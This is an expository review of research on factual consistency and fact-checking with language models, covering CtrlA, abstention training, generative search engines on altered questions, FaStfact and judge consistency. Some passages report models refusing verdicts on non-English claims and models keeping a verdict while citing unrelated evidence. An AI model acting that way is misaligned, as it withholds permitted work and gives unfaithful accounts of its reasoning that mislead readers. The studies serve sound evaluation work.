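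Models give inconsistent answers mainly because their training text contradicts itself. Random choice among likely next words adds to the inconsistency. So does *knowledge editing*, which changes a stored fact directly in the weights but may work for one phrasing and not another. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 13% of rephrased commonsense questions. A model's answers can also differ between languages, since models seem to store some facts separately for each language.

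Developers can train a model on those of its answers that it also accepts when asked to check them, or have it answer several versions of a question and compare the results. Retrieval may be simpler. Su and colleagues further trained models on text that was one-third false. The rate at which Mistral-7B gave its original answers fell by 37.6%, but with the correct evidence in the prompt, the models did as well as before. This type of conflict remains the least studied of the three, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies.

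A model's internal states can also contain a correct answer that its output doesn't. In another experiment in the survey, a probe that read those states was 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers.

### Using confidence to decide when to search

*CtrlA* uses such internal states to decide when a model should retrieve documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it at Huawei, with Guo as a corresponding author, and published it at a conference in 2025. Earlier systems searched when the model was uncertain about its next words, but that is an unreliable sign of whether it knows the answer. A model can be very certain that its next words are "I don't know", and it can be uncertain only because there are many ways to phrase an answer it knows.

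The method starts with pairs of prompts that tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, followed by the same statement. Subtracting one set of internal states from the other, over many statements, gives a direction for honesty at each layer, $v_h^l$. Prompts about a confident and an unconfident person give a direction for confidence, $v_c^l$. While the model writes word $k$, CtrlA uses both:

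$$\hat r_k^{\,l}=r_k^{\,l}+\lambda v_h^{\,l},\qquad c_k=\text{scale}\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} r_k^{\,l}\cdot v_c^{\,l}\Big)-\tau$$

Here $r_k^l$ is the internal state at layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, $\lambda$ sets how strongly to push the model towards honesty, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $c_k$ is negative for any word that adds new information, the system searches and rewrites the passage using what it finds.

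In a small test, the confidence signal correctly identified 47 of 50 answerable questions and 42 of 50 unanswerable ones. With Mistral-7B, CtrlA answered 61.8% of questions correctly on PopQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 25.7% without retrieval and 51.9% with a single search for every question. The honesty adjustment contributed relatively little, since the score was 58.5% without it and 60.2% when the model was simply asked to be honest. CtrlA searched less than a rival called DRAGIN on one multi-step test, averaging 2.01 searches per question against 2.84, but more on another, averaging 3.28 against 3.02.

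CtrlA is weakest when a model is confident in something false or outdated. A model that is confident about the job gains up to February 2020 may not search for later figures. *Task Matters* cites evidence that stronger models can be more confident in their own incorrect knowledge than in a document that corrects it, and in those cases CtrlA would not correct the error.

### Training a model to abstain

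When the documents don't contain an answer, the model should decline to give one. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), including Guo, tried to train models to do this on questions about time. When asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although the correct response was that there was no answer.

They used TimeQA, a set of over 20,000 questions with accompanying documents, some of them unanswerable, and compared two kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate correct answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries several answers and learns from the rewards they earn. Before the reinforcement learning, the model studied one to two thousand examples of step-by-step reasoning by a stronger model. The reward for an answer was:

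| | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | word overlap, plus 1 for an exact match | 0 |
| Model abstains | 0 | 1 |

After reinforcement learning, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched the reference answer exactly on 43.4% of the easy questions and 35.8% of the hard ones. GPT-4o, with the same documents and no special training, scored 40.0% and 30.0%. The 2025 reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model, with 44.1% and 37.1%.

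Abstention improved much less. Supervised fine-tuning made the small model overconfident. The model wrongly abstained less often, but it also answered more of the unanswerable questions. On the easy set, reinforcement learning led to more correct abstentions than fine-tuning did, but on the hard set it led to fewer.

The reward may be part of the reason. An exact answer earns 2 points, a correct abstention earns 1, and a wrong guess earns 0. If a model is sure of its answer to a question, assuming the question has one, it will score higher on average by answering unless it puts the chance that the question is unanswerable above two-thirds. The share of unanswerable questions in training also matters. At 12.4%, the model rarely abstained, and at 50%, it abstained on everything.

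The skill also transferred badly. On SQuAD, a reading test that isn't about time, the untrained small model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, though it also abstained on 1,047 that had answers. After reinforcement learning on the easy time questions, it abstained on only 11 of the 1,531. Fine-tuning didn't always reduce abstention. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, abstained correctly 193 times before fine-tuning on the easy time questions and 1,062 times after, while its wrong abstentions rose from 19 to 330.

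## Can language models check facts when they also produce falsehoods?

Most of the leading systems in recent fact-checking contests use language models, which also invent facts. In a survey that predates ChatGPT, Guo and colleagues gave two warnings relevant to whether such models can check facts.

A checker that looks only at a claim's wording will miss a well-written falsehood, and the survey cites evidence that people sometimes trust machine-written text more than human-written text. If a checker relies only on a model's memory, it will spread the model's biases and can't justify its verdicts.

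In 2022 these two warnings applied to different systems. A simple classifier that saw only the claim could learn little more than its style. An LLM that sees only the claim can also draw on its memory, so a developer who uses one to avoid the first problem runs into the second.

### Search engines that write answers

Retrieval ought to help with both problems, since it gives the system something to compare the claim with. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), with Guo as a corresponding author, tested whether it does in *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions*. They altered true sentences from Wikipedia in seven ways, mostly by changing or adding a detail that is easy to overlook. They gave the resulting 534 sentences to three search engines that write their own answers (Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat) and to three models without search. Five people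 judged the answers and agreed closely (κ = 0.85).

The systems had answered about 96% of the original questions correctly. On altered versions of the questions they had got right, GPT-4 failed 18.8% of the time and Bing, which ran on GPT-4, failed 23.3%. GPT-3.5 failed 30.8% and YouChat, which ran on GPT-3.5, failed 39.8%. On average, the plain models failed on 24.4% and the search engines on 31.6%. Hu and colleagues concluded that retrieval makes a system more prone to factual errors on such questions.

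That conclusion depends partly on the choice of Bing mode. The 31.6% average matches Bing's "balanced" mode, but in "precise" mode Bing failed on only 18.5%, no more often than GPT-4 alone. According to Hu and colleagues, the precise mode searched with three or four keywords from the question, while the balanced mode used one. The result may therefore reflect bad retrieval, which can be worse than none, more than retrieval itself.

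Of 200 wrong answers from the engines that Hu and colleagues examined, 32% contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether the e-sports team FPX had won a 2019 world championship in Busan, Bing answered "Yes, indeed!" and then stated, correctly, that the final took place in Paris. Questions with altered numbers had the highest failure rates, above 50% for all three engines. But when the question left a blank for the number instead of supplying a wrong one, Bing and Perplexity made no errors and YouChat failed on 13%. The engines could find the fact but didn't detect that it contradicted the question, and detecting such contradictions is most of a fact-checker's job.

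Citations were a weak safeguard. In Bing's precise mode, 81% of them supported the sentence they were attached to, but many citations were irrelevant to the altered detail. When the annotators removed irrelevant citations, precision fell by 34% for Bing's balanced mode and by over 40% for YouChat. CiteCheck (2025), also part of Guo's work, addresses the narrower question of whether citations support the text.

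These engines date from early 2024, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what people use now.

### FaStfact, step by step

*FaStfact* checks long answers written by language models. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), with Guo again a corresponding author, built it because earlier tools were slow and often checked the wrong things. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that such tools can take 100 seconds or more per answer.

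The earlier tools split an answer into claims one sentence at a time. In one 19-sentence answer, Wan and colleagues found fault with 39 of the 57 claims that a tool called SAFE extracted. One was "The implications are significant", which nobody can check without knowing which implications. FaStfact instead gives the model a chunk of many sentences, or the whole answer, and asks for claims that make sense on their own. This takes fewer calls to the model and works better. The number of claims came closest to the human count with chunks of 28 sentences or more.

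In the same pass, the model labels each claim from its own knowledge, a step called *pre-verification*. The label can be definite (supported, non-supported or irrelevant) or uncertain, such as "likely supported" or "unsure". FaStfact accepts the label and skips the search only if it is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. CtrlA's developers distrusted next-word probabilities because an answer can be phrased in many ways. That is less of a problem here because the next word is the verdict.

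FaStfact searches the web for evidence on the remaining claims. It downloads full pages, which average about 7,000 words, while earlier tools used the short previews in search results, about 24 words each. A keyword search picks out the most relevant passages, and a model reads them and gives the final verdict. Some of the labels, including "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", come from AVeriTeC.

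Wan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. An earlier tool found only fragments and answered "not enough evidence". FaStfact found a table with sales of 296.65 million phones in 2010 and 1,423.9 million in 2015, and refuted the claim. The verdict is right, but the reasoning isn't. The model argued that growth varied from year to year, between 14% and 59%, so it could not have been 27% annually. People who quote an annual rate over five years usually mean the average, which here is

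$$\left(\frac{1{,}423.9}{296.65}\right)^{1/5}-1\approx 37\%$$

That refutes the claim properly. By the model's argument, a claim of 37% would have been false too.

Ten annotators corrected FaStfact's output on 400 answers. They agreed with 85.3% of its exact labels, and with 92.9% when labels were grouped only as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. These figures are probably a little high, because the annotators started from the system's output and about 76% of the claims were supported. The comparison with other tools uses a score that combines the share of claims that are supported with how close the number of supported claims is to the number of claims annotators expected. The average score based on the annotators' labels was 0.792.

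| Tool | Average score | Average error in number of claims | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 21.3 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.1 | 4,480 |

FaStfact uses about a ninth as many tokens as SAFE and a quarter as many as VeriScore. Tokens are the word pieces a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. FacTool is even cheaper, but it rates almost everything as correct.

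FaStfact's average score nearly matches the annotators' because its errors cancel out. It scored biographies at 0.677, above the 0.522 given by the annotators' labels, and open-ended questions at 0.774, below the annotators' 0.889. It also agreed with the annotators least on biographies, where it matched 68.7% of their labels exactly. This is worrying because biographies had by far the most false claims.

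### What pre-verification costs

Pre-verification relies entirely on the model's memory. In tests on answers from thirteen models, FaStfact pre-verified an average of between 58 and 78% of claims, so it apparently settles most claims without looking anything up.

The survey's second warning applies in full to the claims that FaStfact judges from memory. FaStfact provides no evidence for these verdicts, and its confidence threshold doesn't help with mistakes that many websites repeat, because a model will accept them with confidence. The agreement figures don't show how much harm these mistakes do, because they combine claims judged from memory with claims checked against web pages.

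A few confident mistakes may be acceptable in a rough average over thousands of answers, but not when a reader wants to know why a particular claim is false. Even the averages need careful interpretation, because the conference version of *FASTFACT* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ranks GPT-4o first among the models tested, while the other version ranks a Gemini model first.

Using larger chunks also saves money without giving up the evidence. Rajendhran and colleagues instead trained a small model to extract and verify all the claims in an answer at once, using about 4,000 tokens of Google results, which saves money too.

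### Is the judge consistent?

A checker that contradicts itself must be wrong some of the time. Liu, Guo and colleagues defined three kinds of consistency and tested ten models for them in *Aligning with Logic* (2024; published at a conference in 2025).

*Transitivity* means that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The researchers measured it as the share of random groups of items in which the model's preferences never run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

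*Commutativity* means that the judgment stays the same when the two items swap places in the prompt. *Negation invariance* means that negating the question reverses the answer. If a checker labels "manufacturing employment rose between 2010 and 2019" as supported, it should label "manufacturing employment did not rise between 2010 and 2019" as refuted on the same evidence. If it labels both as supported, it has made a mistake, whatever the employment figures are.

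The tests used comparisons between pairs of items, not true and false claims, so that example is only an illustration. The models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and how two events were ordered. The ranges below are for models that answered directly, and the guessing column shows the scores coin flips would give. For transitivity, five items make ten pairs, which allow 1,024 possible sets of preferences. Only 120 of those sets form a ranking.

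| Property | Guessing | Comparing summaries | Ordering events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, five items | 12% | 83–96% | 86–97% |
| Commutativity | 50% | 53–78% | 56–92% |
| Negation invariance | 50% | 49–85% | 50–91% |

Ordering events is closer to fact-checking than judging summaries is, because it usually has a right answer. On this task, the best model, DeepSeek's 2024 chat model, scored above 90% on all three measures, but the worst models were barely better than guessing on two of them. Asking models to reason step by step often made their judgments less transitive. GPT-3.5's transitivity score on summaries fell from 83% to 63%, perhaps because the model applied slightly different standards to each comparison.

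A model can be consistent without being accurate. Mistral-7B's preferences between summaries were 95% transitive, but its choices matched people's on only 64% of pairs. Liu and colleagues found that models whose judgments didn't depend on the order of the items tended to match people's judgments more often, so it is worth swapping the order as an easy test of any model that judges evidence. They also improved consistency by turning noisy training comparisons into a ranking and adding the comparisons that follow from it. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

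### Memory against evidence

Three later studies, none of them by Guo, test the two warnings more directly.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, compared checking a model's answers against evidence with checking them by the model's internal signals, such as how probable its words were, what its internal states looked like and whether it gave the same answer when asked again. Two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, answered 500 questions from each of six sets. A third model, which was given the correct answers and evidence, then labelled their answers, and human checkers agreed with over 97% of its labels. The methods being tested were not given this material, so the evidence-based ones had to search Wikipedia.

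Neither approach was consistently better. The best internal method beat the best evidence-based method on four of the six sets for the smaller model and on three for the larger one. These counts slightly overstate how well the internal methods did, because the best was chosen from thirteen internal methods but only four evidence-based ones.

More usefully, the two kinds of method tend to fail on different answers. When one method was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, while another method of the same kind was right about 50% of the time. Combining the two kinds gave the best result in ten of the twelve comparisons, though the best combination varied.

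A checker that searches for evidence can still get the verdict wrong. In one case, a model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The search found nothing relevant, and the checker labeled the answer a hallucination when it should have said there was not enough evidence. Given the right page, it labeled the same answer factual.

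Su and colleagues weaken the second warning in one respect, since a model's internal signals catch errors that a search misses. But a signal such as low word probability is not a justification, and many of these methods work only while the model is producing the answer, so they can't check a politician's claims.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, removed that last restriction. They gave three small open models claims from any source, including AVeriTeC, and compared 18 methods on nine datasets. They scored each method by how often it rated a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

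Simply using the probability of the claim's words gave 0.688. This is close to the kind of checker in the first warning, and it did badly on the rarest subjects. Asking the models for a verdict gave 0.720, and asking them with five Google previews in the prompt gave 0.775. The best method without search, INTRA, reached 0.733. It trains a simple classifier on the model's internal states at each of the middle layers and combines their estimates:

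$$\text{INTRA}(y)=\sum_{l}\beta_l\, q\big(p_l(\text{true}\mid y)\big)+b$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability, estimated from layer $l$, that claim $y$ is true, $q$ puts the layers on a common scale, and the weights $\beta_l$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training. INTRA needed about a twentieth of the computing time of the method with search. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 0.840 without search.

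A model's memory is evidently more useful for checking facts than could have been expected at the time of the 2022 survey. The comparison is a little unfair to retrieval, however, because the search supplied only short previews, which FaStfact replaced with full pages. Bias also remains a concern. In the five languages with enough claims to analyse, the best method for each scored between 0.59 (Portuguese) and 0.71 (Romanian), well below the overall average. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked for verdicts on claims that weren't in English, the models refused or did something similar in up to 58% of cases.

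The third study tests whether models use the evidence they are given. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, and did this four times. A model that relies on the evidence should soon switch to "not enough information".

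In one case, a model labelled the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London as supported and cited the right sentence. When that sentence was no longer available, the model kept the same verdict but cited an unrelated sentence. Its justification was not faithful, and a reader who saw only the second answer might not have noticed.

The table shows how much of each model's initial accuracy on FEVER remained after the deletions. Lower is better.

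| Model | Initial accuracy | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That seems too strong for Gemini and Qwen. A document often contains several sentences that support a claim, so a model can reasonably keep its verdict after one is deleted, and these two kept almost none of their verdicts after four deletions. The conclusion looks fairer for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, at least on FEVER, whose Wikipedia facts were probably in the models' training data. On scientific claims, GPT-4o-mini kept only 1% of its verdicts.

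The fine-tuned model is the most troubling case because it had the highest accuracy in the table, yet the evidence made almost no difference to its verdicts. Part of the reason may be that the training claims were all either supported or refuted, so the model had no examples of when to abstain. The remedy was to train it on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, with "not enough information" as the correct answer when the evidence was missing. This almost eliminated the problem on FEVER with little loss of accuracy. The loss was larger on climate claims, where accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% for ordinary fine-tuning.

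The survey's second warning also applies to checkers that retrieve evidence. Such a system can still base its verdict on what it learned in training and add a citation afterwards, and it will get credit for this on a test that scores only verdicts.
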